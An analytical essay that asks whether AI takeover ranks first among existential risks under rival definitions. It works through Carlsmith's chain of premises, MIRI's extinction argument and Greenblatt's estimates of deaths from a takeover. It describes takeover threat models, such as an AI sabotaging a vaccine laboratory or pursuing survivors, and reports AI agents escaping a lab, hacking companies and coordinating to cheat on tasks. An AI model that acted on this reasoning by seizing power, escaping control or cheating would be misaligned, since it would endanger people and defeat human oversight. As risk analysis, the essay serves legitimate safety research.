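# Whether AI takeover ranks first under every definition of existential catastrophe

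## What the rival definitions say and how each produces a ranking

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The usual candidates are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, and researchers who compare them often put AI first. A close rival is the engineered pandemic, in which a deliberately modified or designed pathogen spreads through an attack or an accident. These rankings order hazards by how likely they are to cause an existential catastrophe, but writers disagree about what counts as one. Some count only the death of every human, while others also count a world where billions live under a tyranny that nobody can remove, so two people could agree on every forecast about AI and viruses and still rank the two hazards differently.

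AI takeover is the outcome in which AI systems that no human group controls seize effectively all power, whether or not humans survive. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) sets out why some researchers take it seriously. AI systems may eventually outperform people in many domains, outnumber them, and run much of the economy and the armed forces. Some of these systems will pursue goals. Money and control over technology help with almost any goal, so systems with very different aims would all have a reason to gather power. Ensuring that their goals include respect for people is an unsolved technical problem. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

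He also distinguishes several things humans might lose in a takeover: control over what they do, the capacity to build decent lives, or any influence over where civilisation goes. He treats extinction as a separate question. A takeover is therefore defined by who holds power, not by how many people die or how good the future is afterwards.

### Extinction

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, uses the extinction-only definition, limiting his review to the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" To qualify, an event would have to eliminate virtually all humans across every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like this definition because it is a natural division that anyone can understand, and they recommend the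 plain term "extinction risk" wherever it will do. Forecasters can also apply the definition without making any moral judgement.

They object that the extinction-only definition can identify the wrong event as the catastrophe. They imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Under that definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although most of the damage came when the regime took over.

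Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts from "the extinction of the human species" and revises it step by step. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Nor should the biological species matter in itself. For Greaves, what makes humans special is their intelligence and their sentience (the capacity to feel). If *Homo sapiens* evolves into something else, or gives way to artificial descendants that share those traits, nothing terrible need have happened from an impartial point of view. The definition also can't be limited to life on Earth, because settlers on other planets could carry on after the Earth became uninhabitable. But the existence of unrelated aliens elsewhere should not make the loss of all Earth-originating life any less of a catastrophe. She ends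 with "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

The new wording matters a good deal for AI but changes almost nothing for an asteroid or a virus, which would leave no intelligent successor. An AI takeover that kills every human leaves behind something intelligent that came from Earth, and whether it is an extinction event in Greaves's sense depends on whether the machines can feel. She adds that even unfeeling machines might create large numbers of beings with good lives, in which case the takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. From here on, "extinction-only" refers to the plainer definition, the death of all or nearly all humans.

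### Mass death or collapse

Other definitions set a threshold of damage. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who proposed that a disaster is a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or does 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, by the estimates he reports, so it would count under the first definition but not the second.

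Strictly, these thresholds define "global catastrophic risk", a wider class than existential risk. But people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, a practice that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* criticises, and a ranking made under one label then circulates under the other. A mass-death or collapse definition covers any event that kills a set share of humanity or ends industrial civilisation, whether or not humanity recovers.

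The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked that indifference to recovery in a thought experiment that Bostrom (2013) quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger gap between peace and the 99% war. He held that the gap between the two wars is very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and humanity could use that time only if the last 1% survived. A mass-death definition puts both wars in the same category.

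It also misses disasters that don't involve deaths. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives the example of a "desired dystopia", a deeply flawed world that most of its inhabitants favour. Such a world could arrive without a spike in deaths or economic damage, and possibly nobody living in it would recognise it as a catastrophe.

### Lost potential

Most of the literature instead defines existential catastrophe by its effect on the future. Bostrom (2002) introduced the concept in *Existential Risks*, defining an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted such "terminal" risks with "endurable" ones. He wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but still endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

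Bostrom's 2013 definition covers "premature extinction" and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". He lists three ways to fail besides extinction. Humanity might stagnate permanently before it reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible. It might reach maturity in a form that is dismally and irreparably flawed. Or it might reach maturity in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. In his example of the flawed form, machines replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience, so the future is wealthy and capable but arguably empty of value.

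In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This could happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. New dark ages would be terrible but do not qualify. Ord leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain. Convergence Analysis would specify the loss of "the vast majority" of the potential and put smaller permanent losses in a separate category.

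Bostrom and Ord both mean to include non-human successors in "humanity". Bostrom uses the word to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think the biological concept of a species tracks what we value. Greaves points out that Ord intends it as shorthand for much the same thing. Bostrom also suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. For both philosophers, a civilisation of valuable machines could therefore count as fulfilling humanity's potential.

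Because the definition is this broad, forecasting existential catastrophe is no longer purely factual. Bostrom accepts that extinction and stagnation are descriptive matters, while calling a mature civilisation "flawed" requires a view about what is worth having. A forecaster who puts 5% on existential catastrophe from AI has therefore made an ethical judgement, usually without stating it.

### Lost expected value

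Cotton-Barratt and Ord identified a problem with requiring the loss to be "permanent". Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, because it is exactly the kind of thing people who worry about existential catastrophes want to avoid. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, and calling it an existential catastrophe becomes very odd. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, and propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability, and "value" is whatever we care about. Under this definition, if the regime later removes the last hope of escape, that is a second existential catastrophe.

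Greaves goes further and argues that "potential", properly understood, was expected value all along. She considers three readings. The first is the value of the best future that remains possible. But hardly anything becomes strictly impossible (a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity), and a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would not reduce potential in this sense. The second is how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. This assumes away many of the scenarios that cause concern, which are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act so well. The third reading, on which potential falls as probability moves from good futures to bad ones, is the only one left, and it is the same as expected value.

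Her test can be written as an inequality. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

where E[V] is expected value as things stand, E_C[V] and E_X[V] are expected value if C or X were to happen, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. "If C were to happen" means tracing what C would bring about, as opposed to what news of C would reveal: learning that an unbreakable regime is already in place is dreadful news, but the learning does no damage. In her preferred definition she also requires the loss to be permanent, to keep out a brief, enormous burst of suffering after which life returns to normal.

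The choice of α can decide whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. If today's expected value is 100 and extinction is 0, an event must push expected value below 50 to qualify when α is 50%, and below 10 when α is 90%. A takeover that left survivors and machines with a future worth 30 would therefore qualify at 50% but not at 90%.

The argument about "potential" seems right, and it implies that a hazard's rank should differ little between the potential-based and expected-value definitions, provided that people use the same threshold and the same values. But it assumes, as Greaves acknowledges, that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some theories that give special weight to existing people or to relieving suffering may not support that assumption, and anyone whose theory doesn't support it needs a different benchmark.

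### From a definition to a ranking

Once a definition says which outcomes count, a ranking is simple arithmetic. List the outcomes a hazard could lead to in some period, such as the next century, so that no two overlap. The hazard's score under definition D is then

score of hazard h under D = Σ P(h leads to outcome o) × c(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes, and c(o) is 1 if the definition counts the outcome and 0 if it does not. The hazard with the highest score comes first. Under the extinction-only definition, for instance, AI takeover scores the probability of takeover multiplied by its extinction share, meaning the probability that all humans die given that a takeover happens.

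An early ranking shows how adding up different kinds of outcome can matter. In 2002 Bostrom listed hazards separately for each kind of outcome, in rough order of probability, and offered the lists mainly as a basis for discussion. Among "bangs", his word for sudden extinctions, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, one place above a genetically engineered biological agent. Among "shrieks", futures that realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable, a flawed superintelligence appeared again and the pathogen did not. The two hazards are adjacent if only bangs count, but counting shrieks as well raises AI's score and not the pathogen's.

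Ranking by expected loss differs from ranking under the expected-value definition, despite the similar name. The definition assigns each outcome a 1 or a 0, while expected loss replaces c(o) with the fraction of the future's value that the outcome destroys. Suppose one hazard has a 2% chance of an outcome that destroys 60% of the future's value, and another has a 1.5% chance of extinction. With α at 50%, both outcomes count, and the first hazard ranks higher, at 2% to 1.5%. With α at 90%, the first hazard scores 0. By expected loss, the first hazard ranks lower, at 1.2% to 1.5%.

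The two procedures agree when every outcome that counts as an existential catastrophe destroys nearly everything and every other outcome destroys almost nothing. Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", which tells altruists to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, works best under those conditions, and he has a reason to think our world is close to meeting them. His most conservative estimate of what is at stake is at least 10^16 lives of normal length, based on a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. A pandemic that killed half of today's roughly eight billion people would end less than a millionth as many lives. On these assumptions, its rank by expected loss would depend almost entirely on whether it made a permanent collapse more likely.

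The procedures differ on intermediate outcomes, which may include a takeover with well-treated survivors. The essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that the standard vocabulary has entrenched old heuristics and drawn people away from expected-value analysis. That is a fair worry about any 1-or-0 score, but such a score has the practical advantage that a forecaster can estimate the probability without valuing every possible future.

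### Six outcomes under four definitions

The grid gives c(o) for six outcomes. A question mark means that people who accept the definition could still dispute the entry.

| Outcome | Extinction-only | Mass death or collapse | Potential-based | Expected-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that kills everyone | 1 | 1 | 1? | 1? |
| AI takeover with powerless survivors | 0 | 0? | 1? | 1? |
| Succession by valuable AI | 1? | 0? | 0? | 0? |
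| Human dictatorship that AI makes permanent | 0 | 0? | 1? | 1? |
| Pandemic that kills everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pandemic that kills half of humanity, then recovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0? |

Only the pandemic that kills everyone has the same undisputed answer in every column. A takeover that kills everyone leaves the machines behind, and the 1s on the right are based on the assumption that those machines will create little of value.

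If a takeover leaves survivors without power, the mass-death entry depends on how many people die during the takeover, and the entries to its right depend on what the machines do afterward. Bales mostly sets aside whether losing control would be bad, but notes that a cruel dictator losing power differs from people losing democratic control.

Succession means that AI or other beings made by humans replace humanity in carrying on civilisation. If no humans remain at the end, succession scores 1 under the extinction-only definition, though the phrase "mass death" does not fit a peaceful decline well. The 0s under the potential-based and expected-value definitions depend on the broad sense of "humanity", and a reader who accepts only human heirs would change them to 1s.

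Whether the dictatorship counts depends a lot on what the rulers want and how firmly they hold power. The recovered pandemic has its one question mark because the expected-value definition is based on humanity's prospects at the time of the event. If recovery looked very unlikely then, the pandemic could count even though humanity later recovered.

The columns shift the ranking in different directions. Moving from extinction-only to mass death adds an outcome that clearly counts for pandemics, but only outcomes that may count for AI. Moving to lost potential adds AI outcomes that leave people alive, but still excludes the pandemic with recovery. Lost potential does include a plague after which advanced civilisation never returns, an outcome outside the grid that Greaves lists among the cases a good definition should cover.

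### "AI" and "AI takeover" are different entries

Many rankings have an entry labelled "AI", which covers more than AI takeover. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three pathways to global catastrophe. First, people might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI might contribute to military escalation. Second, AI might advance other sciences, such as bioscience, faster than anyone can understand or govern them. Third, people might lose control of a general AI system with superhuman abilities. Only the third pathway can lead to takeover in the sense used here. Bales also distinguishes AI takeover from cases in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power or AI makes the world too complex for people to steer. Bostrom's 2002 lists likewise have separate entries for a superintelligence that takes over with faulty goals and for a small group that rules through the first superintelligence.

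Takeover is one part of "AI", so its score can never exceed the score for "AI", and the gap between them depends on the definition. An AI-backed dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive adds nothing to "AI" under the extinction-only definition. Under a potential-based definition, it can add its whole probability to "AI" but nothing to "AI takeover", because humans are in charge. A ranking also needs an attribution rule, which decides which hazard a catastrophe counts under when it has several causes. Without one, a pathogen that a terrorist designs with an AI system's help could count under both "AI" and "engineered pandemics".

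## The case that AI comes first on every definition

One response to the dispute over definitions is that AI ranks first whichever definition is used. An AI takeover could kill everyone, kill billions, or leave people alive in a future they no longer control, so every definition would count at least some takeovers as existential catastrophes. But takeover ranks first under all of them only if it is fairly probable and a good share of takeovers counts under each. The arguments about agency and permanence are mostly about how large that share is.

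### A hazard that can plan

Unlike a pathogen, an AI system with the goal of eliminating humanity could notice that the crew of a remote research station had escaped infection, and could sabotage the laboratory developing a vaccine.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) compares a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to contain, but a power-seeking AI would also work against the people trying to contain it, and might plan better than they do. In an open conflict it might also copy itself, survive biological weapons that kill its opponents, and have no "return address" for retaliation. Humans would have advantages too, since they built the world's infrastructure for their own use.

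Carlsmith includes biological weapons among the means such a system could use, along with attacks on food, water and air. The agency argument is most persuasive when it builds on this point. A capable and hostile AI could release an engineered pandemic and then pursue the survivors, so if it is both able and willing to kill everyone, it should be at least as lethal as the pathogen alone.

AI would not have to be much smarter than people to take over. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, giving them the advantage if they coordinated.

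Some of this behaviour has already appeared on a small scale. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents support the claim that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes, but they fall far short of a takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

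Agency can also work in humanity's favour, because an AI, unlike a virus, might have a reason to leave people alive. Carlsmith notes that a system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Developers might also train out a willingness to harm people directly but fail to remove the tendency to seek power. He assumes only that killing people could become useful to the AI if they threatened its plans or competed for resources, not that it hates anyone. So agency is a better reason to expect an AI to gain and keep power than to expect it to kill everyone.

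The comparison also slightly understates the danger of pandemics, because people who release a pathogen deliberately can plan too. They could release several pathogens at different times. But they would have to survive their own attack, and they would probably lack the means to hunt down the other survivors.

### Why a takeover would last

Pandemics and even nuclear wars would probably leave some people alive to rebuild. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* contrasts them with an AI that takes control for its own long-term purposes and so has a continuing reason to keep it. The AI would also hold effectively all power, so it could stop anyone from taking control back.

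That seems right for a complete takeover, but many attempts might fall short. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure and people will contain the damage. Frightening failures could then lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. He points out that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in some countries, and that societies have largely refrained from human cloning. He also considers a stalemate, in which an AI has made too many copies of itself for people to destroy and the two sides share power. He doubts this would be stable, since an AI with long-term goals would still have a reason to seek more power.

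A takeover could in principle end if the AI broke down or a rival AI defeated it. A rival AI's victory would not return power to humans, so they could lose it permanently even if no single AI ruled forever.

The permanence of an AI takeover matters most under the potential-based and expected-value definitions. It doesn't raise AI's score under a mass-death definition, which ignores recovery. It does matter under the extinction-only definition, because an AI that spares people at first may still cause their extinction centuries later. A forecast that stops at 2100 would leave out that extinction, though it could include the takeover that led to it.

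### Why takeover might usually end in extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that we should expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to cause human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied this risk for over two decades.

The argument starts with training. Developers cannot write a wish to help people directly into an AI, so they reward outward behaviour, such as answers that people approve of. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives two examples of what could go wrong once the AI has more power than it had in training. It might discover that drugging people is the most reliable way to make them express happiness. Or it might have developed a strange internal preference that it could best satisfy with something as different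 from human flourishing as the sweetener sucralose is from sugar.

More energy and material would help the AI with almost any large project, and humans need some of those resources to live. AISafety.info gives the examples of an AI capturing all the sun's output, changing the composition of the atmosphere or building over the Earth's surface, any of which could kill everyone as a side effect. The AI might also kill people on purpose to stop them from building a competing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win any conflict with humans as easily as a modern chess program beats a human champion.

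*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of MIRI's case that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, concludes that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. For anyone who accepts that figure, the definition hardly matters. Less than 10% remains for every other way humanity might die out, and no serious forecaster gives a pandemic or nuclear war a high enough probability to overtake AI on the other definitions.

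The weakest step in the argument is from unintended goals to lethal ones. *The Problem* rests partly on the claim that most of the outcomes a superintelligence might aim for are incompatible with human life. That may be true across the full range of possible goals, but training doesn't select from that range at random. Systems trained on human writing and human feedback might end up with distorted versions of human concerns, including some concern for keeping people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the distortion is the problem, because a superintelligence would pursue the distorted concerns to extremes. Researchers who think takeover is likely still disagree a lot about how many people would survive it.

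AISafety.info argues that a misaligned AI would be unlikely to build a good civilisation of its own, since joy and consciousness probably wouldn't be useful for its projects. On this argument, a takeover would still count as lost potential even if humans survived.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith makes a more cautious case and gives a probability for each step. The case concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, they make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would allow them to do. The last column below shows the product of the probabilities up to and including each step.

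| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
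| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate came to about 5%, which he called highly unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40%, depending on whether the premises were given low or high probabilities. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021, because AI companies have invested heavily in autonomous agents. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise the original 5% to about 10%.

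The last premise matters most for the ranking. Carlsmith loosely follows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and argues that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would very likely meet it, even if those humans survived.

Carlsmith finds little hope in the idea that intelligent systems will converge on good goals because those goals are objectively right. If a programmer builds a system to lose at chess, greater intelligence won't make it try to win, let alone try to reduce poverty. Intelligent agents might also converge on cooperation because it benefits them, but he thinks it unwise to count on that when the AI is much more powerful than the humans. He allows for other routes to a good outcome, such as AI systems that are conscious and enjoy their lives, but doesn't examine them in detail.

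He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right choice, and that some of those systems may deserve political rights. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI. He worries that people would lose control before they understood the options well enough to choose between them.

That is a good reason to avoid an unintended handover, but it is weaker support for the 95%. An expected-value definition depends on how good the future would be after the handover, and an outcome forced on people can still be good. The lack of consent is still evidence of a worse future, because an AI that took power against people's wishes seems less likely to create what they value. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about this premise very much, yet the argument depends heavily on it. Without it, the argument supports a conclusion only about who holds power, and none of the six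 premises specifies how many people would die.

### How near the danger is

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its own assessment of whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. The company claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its first such report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

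METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions.

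If limited capabilities keep the risk low, they will not do so for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models would need to speed up AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Automated research matters because faster progress would leave less time to notice and correct failures, and correcting them is one of the main ways Carlsmith's chain could break. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

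This evidence bears on when a takeover might become possible. METR's reviewers assessed one company's models and did not compare AI with pandemics. Their findings suggest that a ranking for the next few months could differ considerably from one for the next century, the period Ord used.

### What the forecasts can show

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are probably the best-known ranking of existential risks. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The AI figure is three times the figure for engineered pandemics, so an error of that size in either one could erase AI's lead.

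Ord's figures also combine extinction with unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. Let a be the share of AI's existential catastrophes in which everyone dies, and b the same share for engineered pandemics. AI leads under the extinction-only definition if

a/10 > b/30, or a > b/3.

If every existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic caused extinction, more than a third of those from AI would also have to do so for AI to remain the larger extinction risk. That could well be true, but we can't tell from Ord's totals. The totals are even less useful for a mass-death definition. A nuclear war that killed two billion people and ended in recovery would not count toward his 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war.

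A more recent survey has the same problem. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with the middle half of answers between 14% and 50%. People who already think these risks are large are more likely to work on them and to attend such a meeting, and critics complained that the guest list favoured one school of thought.

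The question didn't mention AI, and the published results include no breakdown by cause. One respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to cause and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. They said this might not make the future bad. Some respondents would not count a future as disempowerment if human values continued to shape it.

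The closest thing to a breakdown by outcome is a question about where to direct more effort. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, while the average answer on misaligned AI takeover was slightly in favour of less work. These answers don't show which outcome respondents thought more likely, because someone might want less work on a danger that already gets plenty of attention.

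Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, are also hard to compare, because some people who give them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk about 20% for doom. The AI researcher Yann LeCun disputes that AI ranks first, and considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

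In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish extinction, a drastic fall in population, a loss of personal autonomy, and a loss of political control that leaves people free in their private lives. They group the first three as "existential risk" and leave out the fourth. This suits their purpose, which is to examine how humanity might survive powerful AI, and they acknowledge that a stricter notion of doom would have a lower probability. But that lower probability could change AI's place in a ranking.

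Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. This estimate comes without a matching one for pandemics, and it could include a plague that people designed with an AI system's help. A proper comparison needs the same people to judge AI and pandemics by the same definition. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, did this in a 2022 tournament. They ranked AI first for extinction, but at a far lower probability than Hubinger's.

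## How many AI takeovers would count if only human extinction counts

Ord's totals don't show how often an AI takeover would kill everyone, and AI's rank under the extinction-only definition depends heavily on that share. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly every takeover by a superintelligence would cause human extinction. Other researchers who take the danger seriously expect most takeovers to leave some humans alive. If they are right, most takeovers would not count under this definition, and AI might rank below engineered pandemics.

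### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people, on average across possible outcomes. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

His estimate covers AIs that have seized effectively all power and are misaligned, meaning they act egregiously against their developers' intentions. He leaves out AIs that gain power by trading with people and mostly honour the deals. Those AIs seem more likely to let people live, so including them would probably lower the extinction share.

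Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greenblatt thinks an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth fast enough to boil the oceans. But the AI would have to give up very little to save people. Keeping them alive, for instance in shelters, would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Delay would put some distant galaxies out of reach, but Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. Leaving the Earth habitable would take more resources than building shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth.

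Even a slight motive could be enough for an AI to spare people. It might care about them a little for their own sake, or others, such as aliens it expects to meet, might make sparing them worthwhile. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other's behaviour. For example, an AI might spare humans because it predicts that a powerful civilisation elsewhere would do something it wants in return.

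He puts the chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to save people at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would fail to save them at 20%. It could fail if the AI were too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or if several AIs were racing each other and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. The AI might also never get round to it, much as large organisations neglect minor goals that would be easy to achieve.

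Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He also sees a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources, so he lowers the chance of failure to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

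Greenblatt doesn't explain why he gives extinction 15% and not the full 25%. But 15% is also the probability he leaves for AIs with no motive to spare anyone. Perhaps he thinks AIs that don't care about humans at all would cause extinction, while AIs that care slightly but act badly on it would leave survivors.

Deliberate killing accounts for the rest of his estimate. An AI might have acquired strange preferences about humans, who are prominent in its training, and want to kill them or change them beyond recognition. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction. Killing people might also help an AI gain or keep power. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

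The three extinction figures add up to 24%, or roughly 25%. (Treating them as independent gives between 22% and 23%, a trivial difference for guesses this rough.) In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected death toll is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of humanity. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that a takeover would probably kill about half of humanity.

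### What counts as extinction

Under Greenblatt's definition, a takeover causes human extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of it and because of it, so a single survivor is enough to avoid extinction. He also counts it as death if people's minds are altered without their consent so drastically that they become very different people. Uploading counts as death only if the person would object to it on reflection. He excludes cases in which well-informed humans choose to die out.

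The 2022 forecasting tournament used a different test. Its question about AI extinction risk also covered a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, according to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The table applies both tests to five possible outcomes of a takeover, ignoring the difference in deadlines.

| Outcome | Greenblatt's definition | Tournament's definition |
|---|---|---|
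| An AI keeps 4,000 people captive and everyone else dies | Not extinction | Extinction |
| 800,000 people survive in scattered places | Not extinction | Not extinction |
| Everyone agrees to uploading and no biological humans remain | Not extinction | Probably extinction |
| Everyone's body survives, but an AI rewrites their minds by force | Extinction | Probably not extinction |
| Well-informed humans choose to die out | Not extinction | Extinction, if AI is the cause |

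The captives could matter a lot in practice, because an AI whose goal only required some humans to exist could keep just a few thousand alive. Any definition that counts the death of "nearly all" humans would treat this outcome as extinction, as the tournament does. It would therefore count a larger share of takeovers as extinction than a definition that requires everyone to die. The difference would be the share of takeovers that leave such a remnant.

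A threshold of 5,000 survivors makes most sense if they are free. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. But captives, however many there were, could rebuild only if the AI let them.

The count also depends on the deadline for extinction. Greenblatt has said he imagined most deaths happening within a few years, while full extinction could take considerably longer. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry, because it could carry out its plans over billions of years. Even a 300-year window could therefore miss some extinctions.

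A survey after the tournament asked about human extinction from AI, assuming that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median answer was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. Neither group was assuming a takeover, so these figures are not the share of takeovers that would end in extinction, but they suggest that an extra century changes some forecasters' estimates much more than others'.

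### MacAskill and Christiano

The philosopher William MacAskill also expects humans to survive if AI disempowers humanity. In May 2026 comments on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he wrote that the chance of the species surviving past 2100 in that case is above 50%, and that he may be "at 80% or more".

His main reason resembles Greenblatt's. By his estimate, sustaining all of today's civilisation would take about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and sustaining the species would take far less. For humans to survive, only a tiny fraction of AIs would need to care slightly about keeping some of them around. AIs might spare humans out of concern or nostalgia, to keep promises made to human allies, or to run scientific experiments on people.

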